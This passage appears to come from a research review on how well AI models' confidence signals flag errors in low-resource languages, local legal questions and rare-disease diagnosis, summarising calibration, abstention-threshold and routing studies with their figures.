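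The second row is less encouraging, because English stayed 6.7 to 13.7 points ahead when the released answers had to meet the same 5% error target in every language. After translation, the model was confident about as often as it is in English, but its confident answers were slightly less reliable. In Swahili, selective error at the 0.9 threshold rose from 5.8% to 7.1% on gpt-6-luna and from 4.0% to 6.1% on Perplexity's interface. Translation raised Khmer coverage on all three interfaces, but it was still the lowest of any language (45% to 60%).

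A weaker translator can lower accuracy. When Fadli and colleagues used a small open translation model to turn regional-language text into Indonesian before giving it to Jev, accuracy fell in 6 of 13 combinations of language and test set. Buginese was an exception because Jev performed so poorly on it that even bad translation raised accuracy by 11.7 points. A human-written Indonesian version raised it by 37.2 points. Translation therefore helps most where the model is weakest in the original language, but machine translation tends to be poor in those languages too.

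Separate thresholds missed the 5% error target about half the time, even with 500 labelled requests per language. This is to be expected, because the method picks the lowest threshold that meets the target on the labelled sample, so the error rate on new requests is about as likely to land above 5% as below it. The misses are often small when there are many labels, but they can be serious when there are few. After the researchers fitted a threshold for Norwegian on 83 requests, 9 of the 58 new requests it let through were wrong.

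A certified threshold leaves a safety margin because the procedure accepts a threshold only if a statistical test shows, with 90% confidence, that the true error rate is at most 5%. If no threshold passes, the system withholds everything. With 300 labels per language, the procedure found a threshold in 63% of cases on Microsoft's interface, 55% on Perplexity's and 11% on gpt-6-luna. The languages that most need protection are the least likely to get a usable threshold. With 500 labels on Perplexity's interface, the procedure always found one for English but did so only 12% of the time for Khmer. If failures to find a threshold count as zero requests handled, the interface handled 78% of requests in English and an average of 46% in the other languages.

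In *One Threshold Does Not Fit All Languages* (Vangala and Navya, 2026), a lightweight classifier sorted news articles in 16 African languages. It used conformal prediction to give each article a set of possible labels, and acted alone only when the set held a single label. With one threshold for all languages, the sets contained the right label 90% of the time overall but only 77.5% of the time in Somali. A separate Somali threshold raised the Somali figure to 90% and the accuracy of the automatic Somali labels from 79.5% to 94.4%. But it also raised the share of Somali articles that went to a person from under 10% to 43%, while the share for Nigerian Pidgin was under 8%.

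Yao and colleagues applied this method to gpt-6-luna. With a separate threshold for each language, the gap in automatic handling between English and the language with the lowest rate grew from 30 to 51 points, and the share of Swahili requests handled automatically fell from 27% to 7%. Part of this change arose because the interface rounds probabilities to two decimals. In most languages the fitted threshold included any intent with a probability of 0.01 or more, so the system could act only when every other intent rounded to zero. With a different conformal score, the gap grew only from 30 to 35 points.

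### When low confidence leads to a better model

All of these systems send low-confidence requests to a person, and the user waits. The user may benefit if the request goes to a more capable model instead. Hossen, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?*, tested this with three pairs of open models, each combining a small model of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters with a larger one of 3 to 4 billion. The small model answered multiple-choice questions in English, Bangla, Hindi and Urdu. The system pooled the questions from all four languages and sent the half with the least confident answers to the larger model. The researchers compared this with a system that sent on half of the questions in each language separately.

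| Average over nine settings | Sent to the larger model | Accuracy, one ranking for all | Accuracy, equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 44% | 61.1% | 62.5% |
| Bangla | 53% | 49.1% | 48.5% |
| Hindi | 51% | 51.9% | 51.6% |
| Urdu | 52% | 47.9% | 47.6% |

English speakers lose the most accuracy here, 1.35 points, because the small model is more confident in English and refers fewer of their questions to the larger one. Accuracy in English is still far higher than in the other three languages. English had the fewest referrals in only five of the nine combinations of task and model pair, while Bangla had the fewest in three and Urdu in one.

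The share of questions referred to the larger model differed by 3 to 30 points between the most and least referred languages. The gap was largest for Qwen3 on reading comprehension, where 28% of English questions and 59% of Hindi ones were referred. This uneven split improved accuracy because the small model already got 72% of the English questions right but at most 43% in the other languages, which left more room for improvement there. Equal shares would have lowered overall accuracy by 0.7 points, and accuracy in the worst-served language from 58.1% to 56.3%. In seven of the nine settings, though, overall accuracy was about the same either way, so a developer who wants equal access to the larger model can usually provide it with little loss of overall accuracy.

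None of this helps if low confidence doesn't identify the errors that the larger model can correct. On a set of harder exam questions, the AUROC for finding those errors averaged 0.51, and routing by confidence was mostly no better than routing at random. The small models got 63% to 86% of answers wrong even in the fifth where they were most confident. On such a task, users who get confident wrong answers lose out, including those who ask in English. Hossen and colleagues tested only small models, and no language with as little text as Ewe, so who gains and who loses may differ in languages with less text.

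The second model can be smaller than the first if it handles the local languages better. Fadli and colleagues sent the 30% of emotion labels on which Jev was least confident to IndoBERT, a small model that they had trained on 3,000 labelled sentences in each regional language. The combined system scored 0.676 on macro-F1, a measure of accuracy that gives each emotion equal weight, while Jev alone scored 0.629 and IndoBERT alone 0.647. The two models tended to make different errors, so IndoBERT could correct some of Jev's. Few of the smallest languages have 3,000 labelled sentences, so general models may be a more realistic fallback for them. On a smaller sample of the same test, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.770 and Jev 0.640, but each answer from Claude cost several hundred times as much.

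## Do models know when a legal question is local?

Software can recognise that a question is in Swahili before answering it, so a service can translate the question or apply a separate threshold. It is harder to recognise which law governs a question. Many people do not say where they live, and when the subject is a familiar one such as tenancy, it can be hard to notice gaps in what the model has learned about one state.

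### Confidence down the American court hierarchy

The first large study of this problem, *Large Legal Fictions* (Dahl, Magesh and colleagues, 2024), tested three models that are now obsolete, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and Llama 2, on questions about 15,000 randomly chosen federal cases. A third of the cases came from the Supreme Court, a third from the appeals courts and a third from the district courts, where most federal cases start. On questions with checkable answers, GPT-3.5 was wrong 69% of the time and Llama 2 88%. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) cites a later error rate of 58% for GPT-4.

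All three models made the fewest errors on Supreme Court cases and the most on district court cases. Among the appeals courts, they did better on those covering California and New York than on those in the middle of the country. Among Supreme Court cases, they made fewer errors on more prominent ones, with prominence measured by how central a case is in the citation network.

Dahl and colleagues measured each model's confidence by drawing ten additional answers with some randomness and counting how many agreed with its most likely answer. They conclude that calibration was worse for lower courts, but their detailed figures only partly support this. The table shows GPT-3.5's results without worked examples in the prompt.

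| Question about a case | Supreme Court: wrong / ECE | Appeals courts: wrong / ECE | District courts: wrong / ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which court decided it? | 0% / 0.000 | 64.5% / 0.322 | 81.5% / 0.163 |
| What is its citation? | 71.4% / 0.069 | 93.6% / 0.073 | 99.6% / 0.043 |
| Who wrote the opinion? | 79.9% / 0.208 | 97.3% / 0.094 | 96.4% / 0.228 |

The first question was trivial for Supreme Court cases because the citation in the prompt identified the court. Between the two lower court levels, calibration was better for the district courts. On citations, all three models were best calibrated for the district courts.

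GPT-3.5 got 99.6% of those district court citations wrong with an ECE of only 0.043. ECE can never be smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy, so

$$\text{average confidence} \;\le\; \text{accuracy} + \text{ECE} \;=\; 0.4\% + 4.3\% \;=\; 4.7\%.$$

Fewer than one in twenty repeated answers matched the first one. Confidence had fallen sharply along with accuracy, as it should in a well-calibrated model, and a confidence threshold for answering would have stopped nearly all the false citations.

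If abstaining had to ensure that 80% of the released citations were right, the model could give citations for at most 0.5% of district court cases and 36% of Supreme Court cases, even though the ECE is worse for the Supreme Court. A model can have a low ECE and still get few answers right, because ECE measures how closely confidence matches accuracy. A low ECE can also reflect an easy test. GPT-3.5 had an ECE of 0.004 when asked whether a district court case existed, but every case in that test was real and the models tended to say yes.

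Confidence fell less when there were fewer plausible answers. By the same calculation, average confidence about who wrote a district court opinion could have been as high as 26%, although under 4% of the answers were right. Dahl and colleagues attribute the high ECE on such questions to the models' tendency to name the most prominent judges and courts. When repeated samples return the same famous name, measured confidence rises.

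The models rarely refused to answer. When a question falsely assumed that a certain judge had dissented, GPT-3.5 accepted the premise in 39% of Supreme Court cases and 78% of appeals court cases. Llama 2 seemed more cautious, accepting it at most 2% of the time, but this was often because it denied that the real case or judge existed. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* suggests that people without a lawyer are especially exposed to the problem of false premises, because they often start from popular misconceptions about the law.

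### Los Angeles, London and Sydney

Comparing places is difficult because their laws differ in size and subject, so Curran, Sporne and colleagues (2025), in *Place Matters*, started from people's problems rather than from the laws. They took 100 requests for legal advice from Reddit, covering housing, employment, family matters, and crime and traffic, and removed anything that revealed the location. They told GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all late-2024 models, that each problem had arisen in Los Angeles, London or Sydney. The models had to answer, cite a provision and summarise it, or say that no written law applied. Two qualified lawyers split the responses between them, with about a quarter going to both, and checked the summaries against the provisions.

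| All three models | Los Angeles | London | Sydney |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cited a law | 91% | 90% | 90% |
| Error, share of all responses | 45% | 55% | 61% |
| Error, share of responses that cited a law | 50% | 61% | 68% |
| Major error, share of all responses | 24% | 37% | 46% |

The first row is the study's closest measure of abstention. The models were much less reliable about Sydney than about Los Angeles, but they cited a law just as often. Gemini said that no law applied in 25 of 100 responses for Los Angeles, 26 for London and 24 for Sydney. When it did cite a law, it was wrong 64% of the time for Los Angeles, 66% for London and 83% for Sydney. Saying that no law applies is not quite a refusal, since it is sometimes the right answer, but it gave Sydney users no extra protection.

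The contrast is sharper within Sydney. Errors appeared in 39% of the responses that cited Australia's federal Fair Work Act and in all 32 that cited the New South Wales Residential Tenancies Act. Some of these errors may have been minor, such as a reference to the wrong subsection, and the lawyers did not grade the advice itself. The chatbots that Ross tested in 2026 got the state's notice rules broadly right, so newer systems may do considerably better.

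Curran and colleagues suggest that the models had seen less text about smaller jurisdictions, which fits the evidence on rare facts. California's law may also be easier to cite because a few large codes contain most of it. The models cited only 37 different laws for Los Angeles, compared with 62 for Sydney and 78 for London. But the use of fewer laws cannot explain why the models did worse on Sydney than on London.

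The researchers also drew ten responses to each question and counted how many matched the most common one word for word. Error rates were lower when more responses agreed. The rank correlation was −0.89 over all models and varied by model from −0.60 for GPT-4o to −0.93 for Gemini. But it seems to compare the average error rate at each of the ten levels of agreement, so it doesn't measure how well agreement would warn of errors in individual responses.

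Curran and colleagues did not report the correlation between consistency and accuracy separately for each place, which a tenant in Sydney would need. Like a pooled AUROC, the overall correlation could be strong partly because responses about Sydney were both less consistent and less accurate than those about Los Angeles.

### Does agreement identify the right local rule?

A test of newer models suggests that consistent answers about state rules are often wrong. Feng (2026), in *Right Number, Wrong State?*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 about income limits for Medicaid, the American public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Each state sets its own limits. The 153 questions covered the limits for pregnant women, infants and parents in all 50 states and the District of Columbia. The models answered each question twice, from memory and with little or no reasoning.

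| | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers, pregnancy / infants / parents | 57 / 68 / 28% | 59 / 48 / 21% |
| Questions with the same answer both times | 142 (93%) | 118 (77%) |
| Errors among those repeated answers | 62 (44%) | 51 (43%) |

Feng ran GPT-5.6 Sol at a setting that removes most randomness, so its high agreement is unsurprising and Claude's figures are more informative. When Claude's two answers matched, 47% were exactly right, and another 9% were the state's own figure under a different reporting convention. When they differed, about a quarter were exactly right. Agreement is some evidence that an answer is right, but someone who accepted only matching answers would still be wrong more than four times in ten. Two samples are a crude measure of agreement, and ten might work better.

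Every reply contained a number. The strict answer format left little room for a refusal, and Feng did not ask the models how confident they were, so the study does not show whether either model would have declined to answer if given the option.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 1,042 questions that legal experts had reviewed. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 90.5% of the multiple-choice questions right. Models did much worse on written answers, where none scored above 0.45 out of 1 for factual correctness and only about half of the legal provisions they cited were correct. Models whose answers stayed closest to the question tended to be less correct.

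When several models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, less often than the best model alone. Manrique and colleagues conclude that consensus does not make answers more reliable.

Complete agreement, however, usually meant that the answer was right. All 15 models were right on 95 of the 305 multiple-choice questions and all wrong on only five, so a system that answered only when they were unanimous would have been right at least 95% of the time while answering about a third of the questions. This is a good result for selective prediction, but running 15 models is costly, and users rarely supply a list of options.

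Measuring any of this for a small jurisdiction requires a reliable answer key. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (2026) tested statute-search tools on unemployment law in all 50 states, using answers compiled by the US Department of Labor. Many of the best tool's apparent errors were valid provisions that the department had missed, and correcting for them raised the tool's accuracy from 83% to 92%. Answer keys for city bylaws or Indigenous law are probably even scarcer, and tests of models' confidence on either are hard to find.

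### Stated confidence and outdated law

Most chatbot users don't see repeated samples or other models' answers, but they could ask the chatbot how sure it is. In *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, John, Singh and Panachakel (2026) asked ChatGPT, Perplexity and the version of Meta AI inside WhatsApp for a verdict and a confidence rating from 1 to 10 on 60 short cases in Indian contract law.

| | ChatGPT | Perplexity | Meta AI |
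|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong verdicts out of 60 | 7 | 14 | 19 |
| Wrong verdicts with confidence of 9 or 10 | 4 | 9 | 19 |
| Right, 50 cases on other contract law | 92% | 80% | 72% |
| Right, 10 cases on the 2018 changes | 70% | 60% | 50% |

A user who trusted only verdicts with a confidence of at least 9 would have accepted all of Meta AI's errors. The prompt may have contributed, because it told the models to answer as a senior judge and give a definitive verdict. John and colleagues do not report how many correct verdicts this user would have rejected.

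India has a great deal of legal text, but much of it predates a 2018 amendment on when courts can order someone to carry out a contract. Under the amended law, a buyer who hires someone else after a seller's breach can recover the cost only after giving at least 30 days' written notice. Perplexity gave a seven-day period that does not exist. In another case, Meta AI treated a disputed point as settled, with a confidence of 10, although the Supreme Court had withdrawn the ruling that seemed to settle it.

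John and colleagues suspect that the volume of older judgments makes the models favour the old rule. Their test cannot confirm this, and it covers only ten cases. But if they are right, a new rule can be sparse in the training data even in a large country. The older text would also supply a plausible wrong answer, so the model might be less uncertain than if it had no training data on the question.

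### When the right authority is missing

When a model doesn't know the local rule that answers a question, it should say so instead of choosing the closest rule it does know. Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, tested a related ability with 5,314 passages from American court opinions. Each passage cites an earlier case, and the model has to pick which of five holdings (statements of what a court decided) the passage cites it for. In 1,670 of the passages, Demir replaced the right holding with a similar one from another case, so the correct answer was a sixth option, "none of these".

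| | Picked a holding when none was right | Chose "none" when a holding was right |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 30% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 38% | 4% |
| Perplexity's decision model | 57% | 2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 67% | 3% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 81% | 3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 86% | 2% |

Jev and Perplexity's model are decision models, which return a probability for each option, while the other four are ordinary chat models. The test covers mostly cheap models at low reasoning settings, so it does not show how the leading models would do. Jev avoided more wrong picks than any other model, but it also rejected a correct holding about a quarter of the time.

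Demir asked for stated confidence only in a pilot, which tested GPT-6 Luna on 1,000 passages. The model picked a holding in 60% of the items that had no correct one, and its stated confidence in those picks averaged 0.91, so a lawyer who relied on it would have been misled. The model's expected calibration error was 0.29, compared with 0.07 and 0.08 for two decision models on the same items.

The model's stated confidence was still of some use. Making the model abstain when its confidence was below 0.90 considerably reduced its wrong picks. But a deployer needs labelled examples to find such a threshold.

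Requiring two different kinds of model to agree also helped. When Demir accepted Gemini's answer only if Perplexity's decision model gave the same one, wrong citations fell from 18.4% to 9.4% of items, but the share sent to a person even though the right holding was available rose from 3.0% to 12.7%. For a court filing, the drop in wrong citations probably justifies the extra referrals.

This experiment tests how a model responds when the correct answer is missing from the options, but not how it handles small jurisdictions. All the passages come from American case law, and the model can compare every option with the passage. A chatbot answering from memory about a state's tenancy law has no list of options to check, and nothing in the question shows that the rule it recalls is the wrong one.

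### The right answer for another country

A model can also be justifiably confident about the wrong country's law. Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, gave seven American and Chinese models 60 short prompts about public rules and services, such as "unemployment insurance and its coverage". None of the prompts named a country. They submitted each prompt in English and in Chinese, and an annotator recorded which country's rules each reply used.

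| All seven models | English prompt: American rules | Chinese prompt: China's rules |
|---|---|---|
| No added instruction | 24% | 51% |
| Told to give only one answer | 74.5% | 53.3% |

With no added instruction, most replies to English prompts compared several countries or stayed general. Telling the models to give a single answer roughly tripled the share of replies that used American rules. For Chinese prompts, the models used China's rules about half the time, with or without that instruction. A Chinese speaker living in Germany could therefore get a fluent account of laws that do not apply to them. Real questions usually contain more clues than these short phrases, so these rates may be lower in everyday use. Wang and Suresh did not measure whether the replies were correct or how confident the models were.

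Even perfect confidence in the assumed law would not protect everyone. Let a share $s$ of the people who send a given question live where the model assumes, and let the answer be right there with probability $a$. Elsewhere, it happens to be right with probability $m$, because some places share the same rule. Then

$$\text{probability that the answer is right for the user} = s\,a + (1-s)\,m.$$

If $s = 0.6$, $a = 0.95$ and $m = 0.2$, the result is 65%. A confidence of 0.95 would be perfectly calibrated on a test that names the jurisdiction in each question, but in use it would be 30 points too high on average and 75 points too high for people who live elsewhere.

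Recalibrating the confidence to 0.65 would make it correct on average, but two users who send identical words would still get the same confidence wherever they live, so no threshold could accept the answer for one and withhold it from the other. Repeated samples do not help if they all make the same assumption about the user's location. The system needs that location. Wang and Suresh recommend that it request the location, or at least begin by stating which country's rules the answer covers. A user in Germany could then see that the answer covers another country's rules, which a confidence of 65% would not show.

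Naming the place does not always solve the problem either. In *CrossLex*, Yang, Tan and colleagues (2026) describe a set of facts to a model and ask for the outcome under Chinese, Californian and German law. For example, if a 16-year-old buys a paid online membership, in China the contract may depend on a guardian's later approval, while in California the minor may be able to cancel it. They found that models could often select the correct set of conclusions but failed to match each one to its legal system. The test may overstate how well strong models perform, because Yang and colleagues kept only questions on which three leading models agreed about both the answer and the supporting law.

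The Medicaid questions all named a state, but both models sometimes gave another state's limit. On 25 of the 153 questions, GPT-5.6 Sol twice gave a wrong figure that is another state's current limit, and Claude did so on 10. For infants in New Mexico, GPT-5.6 Sol gave 405% of the federal poverty level, which is New York's limit. Some of these matches are probably coincidences, since many states have similar limits. Feng reduced that risk by first checking each wrong figure against the state's own past limits and other reporting conventions. Without those checks, the counts would have been 47 and 37. Many of the remaining errors were out of date, especially for parents, for whom both models often gave the right state's limit from an earlier year.

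## Does low confidence flag errors on rare diseases?

A doctor cannot tell a diagnostic system that a patient's disease is rare, the way a tenant can tell a legal chatbot which state they live in, because the disease is what the doctor is trying to identify. There are more than 7,000 rare diseases, and *RareLens* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that together they affect 3.5% to 5.9% of people. Many are documented only in a few case reports, so models have little to learn from. Their early symptoms also overlap with those of common conditions, so even a well-calibrated system will usually rate a common disease as more likely.

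Confidence could still help if it dropped whenever a model was guessing. Small open models name the right ultra-rare disease so seldom that no confidence score could make them reliable for more than a few patients. The strongest model whose confidence has been measured does much better, but its confidence is far less useful when the most informative findings are missing from the patient's record.

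### How much models know

*A systematic assessment of large language models' knowledge of rare diseases* (Groza, Marcello and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on the main clinical features and causal genes of 10,892 diseases in Orphanet, a European catalogue, and compared their answers with lists compiled by experts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet recovered a median of 64% of the known genes and GPT-4o 61%. The models did much worse on clinical features, where the median overlap with the experts' lists was below 0.10 for every model. Overlap here is the number of features on both lists divided by the number on either, so if a model and the experts each list ten features and share two, the overlap is 2/18, or 0.11.

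Some of the mismatches come from gaps in the experts' lists. Groza and colleagues checked 130 features that the two commercial models had named, all in parts of the body that Orphanet's entry for the disease did not cover. Published reports supported 42% of them, another catalogue listed 27%, and 31% were wrong. An evaluator who grades confidence against a single catalogue may therefore count some right answers as errors.

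Knowing a disease's features is also easier than recognising the disease in a patient. When the same six models received lists of findings from real patients, they rarely ranked the right disease in their top ten for more than 10% of patients. *MIMIC-RD* (Eiz AlDin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reported better results from ordinary hospital notes. A language model searched the notes of 1,000 patients for rare diseases, and four medical students checked what it found, which left 145 patients with 192 rare diagnoses. The best of five open models, Llama 3.3 70B, ranked the right disease first in 20% of cases and in its top ten in 40%. It received an average of 128 findings per patient from discharge summaries, far more than a doctor would have at a first visit.

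GPT-5 looks much stronger in the tests by Chen and colleagues. With only the information from a first visit, its first diagnosis was right in 57% of 8,567 cases. Adding test results raised this to 81%. But many of the cases came from published reports, which may have been in GPT-5's training data.

### Accuracy by rarity

Jiang and colleagues measured both accuracy and confidence for each band of rarity. They drew 2,000 records at random from a public collection of 10,374 patients with confirmed genetic diagnoses. Of these patients, 939 had an ultra-rare disease (fewer than ten cases per million people). The others had either a less rare disease or one whose prevalence Orphanet does not document. Each language model received a patient's findings and returned a ranked list of five diseases, with a stated confidence for each.

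| First diagnosis right | Less rare | Ultra-rare |
|---|---|---|
| Eight small open models | 7–41% | 0.7–4.6% |
| Five medical models | 36–47% | 3.6–7.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 41% | 15.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, without reasoning | 48% | 18.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with reasoning | 50% | 22.4% |
| Retriever (a search program, not a language model) | 31% | 25.6% |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a large Chinese open model from 2026, is the newest language model in any of these tests, and the leading models of late 2026 may well do better. The figure with reasoning slightly overstates the model's performance, because the study excluded the roughly 10% of ultra-rare cases, mostly hard ones, where the model ran out of tokens.

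A few famous diseases account for much of the drop in accuracy. Neurofibromatosis type 1 makes up 405 of the 1,167 less rare cases in the full collection. When Jiang and colleagues gave every disease equal weight, the small models' accuracy fell by a factor of about 2 to 6 between the bands, instead of 9 to 25. This may partly explain why Groza and colleagues found no link between how common a disease is and how accurately models describe its features. Prevalence is also an imperfect guide to the amount of training data, since a very rare disease can have a large literature.

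### Too few right answers to select

The next table covers four of the small models on ultra-rare cases. The last two columns cover the tenth of patients for whom a model was most confident, and compare the accuracy a perfect confidence ranking would give with the accuracy stated confidence gave, with ties broken in the model's favour.

| Model | First diagnosis right | AUROC of stated confidence | Top tenth, perfect ranking | Top tenth, actual |
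|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 1.7% | 0.571 | 17% | 14% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6% | 0.509 | 46% | 13% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 4.2% | 0.777 | 42% | 28% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 4.3% | 0.905 | 43% | 24% |

Stated confidence was close to useless for flagging errors in the two smallest models. In the 32-billion-parameter model, it ranked right diagnoses above wrong ones very well, yet among the 10% of diagnoses with the highest confidence, three quarters were still wrong. Even a perfect confidence score could raise that group's accuracy to at most 43%, because the model diagnosed only 4.3% of the patients correctly. Llama-3.1-8B also got few diagnoses right, and its stated confidence did not distinguish them from the wrong ones.

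As explained earlier, the share of cases a model can answer is at most its accuracy divided by the required accuracy. If half of the released diagnoses had to be right, the eight small models could answer at most 1.5% to 9.2% of ultra-rare cases, however well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. The limit is higher if a doctor only needs the right disease to appear somewhere in the list of five. By that standard, it is at least 10% for four of the eight models, although Jiang and colleagues did not show that any of them reaches 50% accuracy on that many cases.

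The 32-billion-parameter model ranks its answers best, but its stated confidence would still badly mislead a doctor. Its ECE rose from 0.42 on less rare diseases to 0.73 on ultra-rare ones. If it was overconfident at every confidence level, its average stated confidence fell only from about 83% to about 77%, while its accuracy fell from 41% to 4%.

Token-probability confidence failed differently in the same model. It tended to rank wrong diagnoses above right ones for ultra-rare diseases, but not for less rare ones. One possible reason is that token probability partly reflects how familiar a disease's name is, which would favour a well-known wrong name over an obscure right one. Reversing the threshold would help patients with ultra-rare diseases but harm those with less rare ones, and the doctor does not know which group a patient belongs to. Token probability was the worse of the two signals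 for rare diseases, but Grimbly found it was the better one for African languages, so a developer cannot assume that the best confidence score in one sparse-data region will be the best in another.

Stated confidence is also coarse. The small models in the table used only 5 to 14 different values. Llama gave the same value to so many answers that the nearest usable threshold released 92% of its answers. Some developers ask for even fewer levels. *From Answers to Policies* (2026) includes a prompt that has GPT-5.4 rank five genetic diseases and label its confidence high, moderate or low.

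DeepSeek-V4's stated confidence worked much better. In the tenth of ultra-rare cases where each setting was most confident, Flash was right 69% of the time, Pro 76%, and Pro with reasoning 79%. Again, these figures are with ties broken in the model's favour. With ties broken at random, only one of the three settings appears to reach 50%.

### Putting a search program first

The retriever in the accuracy table compares a patient's findings with expert-written profiles of 8,553 genetic diseases and gives more weight to findings that few diseases share. Its confidence is the gap between the scores of its top two candidates.

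Jiang and colleagues built a retriever-first system around it. The system reports the language model's first diagnosis if the retriever also ranks that disease in its top five, and otherwise reports the retriever's first choice. It endorses its diagnoses for the 10% of patients with the largest gap. Among ultra-rare cases, the endorsed diagnoses were right 74% to 83% of the time, depending on the language model. On their own, the four small models were right 2% to 18% of the time, but their coverage varied because of the ties. At the same 10% coverage, with ties broken in their favour, small models were right 3% to 28% of the time.

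The language model contributes almost nothing to this result. The retriever alone was right 81% to 84% of the time on the patients the system endorsed. Jiang and colleagues trained a classifier to choose between the two diagnoses for each patient, and it beat the retriever by at most 0.2 percentage points.

The retriever's accuracy is uncertain, however, because experts often wrote a patient's record and the disease's profile from the same published paper. To correct for this, the researchers deleted every finding in the right disease's profile that only the patient's own paper supported. The retriever's accuracy on ultra-rare cases fell from 49.4% to 25.6%, the figure in the table. A stricter correction, which also deleted findings that other papers confirmed, lowered accuracy to 5.2%, and the most confident tenth of answers were then right only 12.3% of the time.

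The stricter correction discards real knowledge, so the milder one is probably closer to the truth. On 243 ultra-rare cases from three independent collections, the retriever was right 23% of the time, with accuracy ranging from 0% to 54% between collections. Under either correction, the most confident tenth of its diagnoses was at least 2.4 times as accurate as its diagnoses overall. The gap therefore helps distinguish correct diagnoses from wrong ones, but a hospital cannot count on 80% accuracy. Certifying that figure for a tenth of patients would require about 26,600 ultra-rare cases.

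The benefit also goes to patients whose doctors have already recorded many findings. The system endorsed no diagnoses for the 217 patients with only one or two findings, but it endorsed one for 25% of those with more than 15. Yet the retriever was right for 19% of the patients with one or two findings, close to the 24% for patients with eight to eleven. The gap between candidates tends to grow with the number of findings, so a patient at a first visit can have the right disease at the top of the list and still get no endorsement.

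High-confidence errors can be serious. Across all 2,000 patients, the most confident tenth of diagnoses included 58 wrong ones. Fifteen of these would still have pointed to the right genetic test, but seven of the fifteen had the wrong inheritance pattern, so the family would have been told the wrong risk for relatives and future children.

### Is the right answer on the list at all?

The "two decisions" in the title of the study are whether the first candidate is right and whether the list contains a right answer at all. Jiang and colleagues argue that they need different confidence scores. They split the score $s$ of disease $d$ for patient $x$ into two parts:

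$$s(d \mid x) = b(x) + r(d \mid x).$$

Here $b$ is the part of the score that all diseases share for that patient, and $r$ is the part specific to each disease. Subtracting the second candidate's score from the first's cancels $b$ and leaves $r_1 - r_2$.

For both the retriever and Exomiser, a tool that clinicians use to rank genes, the gap between the top two scores was better than the top score at identifying correct diagnoses. Suppose a patient with 30 findings scores 90 and 88 for the top two diseases, and a patient with eight findings scores 40 and 25. The top score favours the first patient's diagnosis, even though two diseases are almost tied, while the gap favours the second's. Among ultra-rare cases, the retriever's most confident tenth was right 46% of the time when chosen by top score and 81% when chosen by the gap. When Exomiser ran on patients' findings without their genetic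 data, its top score could not pick out a tenth because 228 patients tied. The tenth chosen by the gap was right 29% of the time, compared with 13% overall.

But $b$ may show that nothing on the list fits. A patient whose disease is missing from the catalogue may match every profile poorly, and the gap does not reflect that poor fit. Every patient in the collection had a catalogued disease, so the researchers tested this on a search engine for scientific abstracts instead. They hid a quarter of the abstracts, which left 24% of the 300 queries with no relevant result.

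| AUROC with a quarter of abstracts hidden | Top score | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Is the first result relevant? | 0.753 | 0.833 |
| Is there any relevant result? | 0.717 | 0.680 |

Each score was better for one of the two decisions. Even for the first decision, a developer cannot choose between them from the scores alone. Jiang and colleagues prove this by constructing two sets of cases with identical scores, where the right answers have the largest gaps in one set and the highest top scores in the other. A hospital can only tell which set its own cases resemble by using cases with known diagnoses.

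### Missing information

Language models are poor at noticing when the right answer is missing from a list of options. *When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) took 500 four-option questions from Indian medical entrance exams and replaced the right option in each with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". The questions cover general medicine, not rare diseases.

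| | GPT-5 | GPT-4o | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, original questions | 83% | 78% | 50% |
| Average stated confidence, original questions | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| Chose "insufficient information", right option removed | 19% | 38% | 24% |
| Average stated confidence, right option removed | 0.69 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| Wrong with confidence above 0.8, right option removed | 19% | 43% | 76% |

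GPT-5 abstained least often of the three models, but its stated confidence fell the most. Withholding answers with confidence below 0.8 would have stopped about 77% of its wrong answers, so a deployer would do better to filter by stated confidence than to rely on the model to abstain. The same threshold might also withhold many right answers on ordinary questions, where GPT-5's average confidence was just above 0.8.

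The test is somewhat unfair to the models. The questions still contained all their clinical details, so "none of the above" would have been a more accurate option than "insufficient information". In another part of the study, Tahermazandarani and colleagues added warnings that details might be missing, and the models' confidence hardly changed. But no details were missing and accuracy hardly changed either, so there was little reason for confidence to fall.

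Jiang and colleagues deleted the most distinctive 30% of each patient's clinical findings and ran DeepSeek-V4-Pro again without reasoning. Its accuracy on ultra-rare cases fell from 18.6% to 5.6%. The tenth of its answers with the highest confidence were right only 21.5% of the time, compared with 62.4% for the retriever's most confident tenth. If DeepSeek's confidence had ranked its correct answers above all its wrong ones, its figure could have reached about 56%, so much of the shortfall came from poor ranking. Deleting the most distinctive findings first is a worst case, but it resembles an early visit, before anyone has ordered the specialised tests.

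### Screening for any rare disease

A system could also flag patients who may have a rare disease and leave the diagnosis to others. In *RareAlert*, an earlier paper from the RareLens project, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had ten language models score each patient's risk using only the history and examination from a first visit. The raw scores were poor guides to the actual risk. Patients without a rare disease most often got a score of 75 to 80, and most pairs of models gave the same patient the same score less than 20% of the time. The researchers used a machine-learning model to combine the scores, then trained one small language model to reproduce the result.

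This model, also called RareAlert, had an AUROC of 0.917 for distinguishing patients with a rare disease from other patients. GPT-5 alone reached 0.905, and a plain average of the ten models' scores reached 0.909, so combining the scores in a more elaborate way added little. The test cases mixed published case reports with hospital summaries, so if the rare diseases were mostly in the reports, a model could have scored well partly by recognising the writing style.

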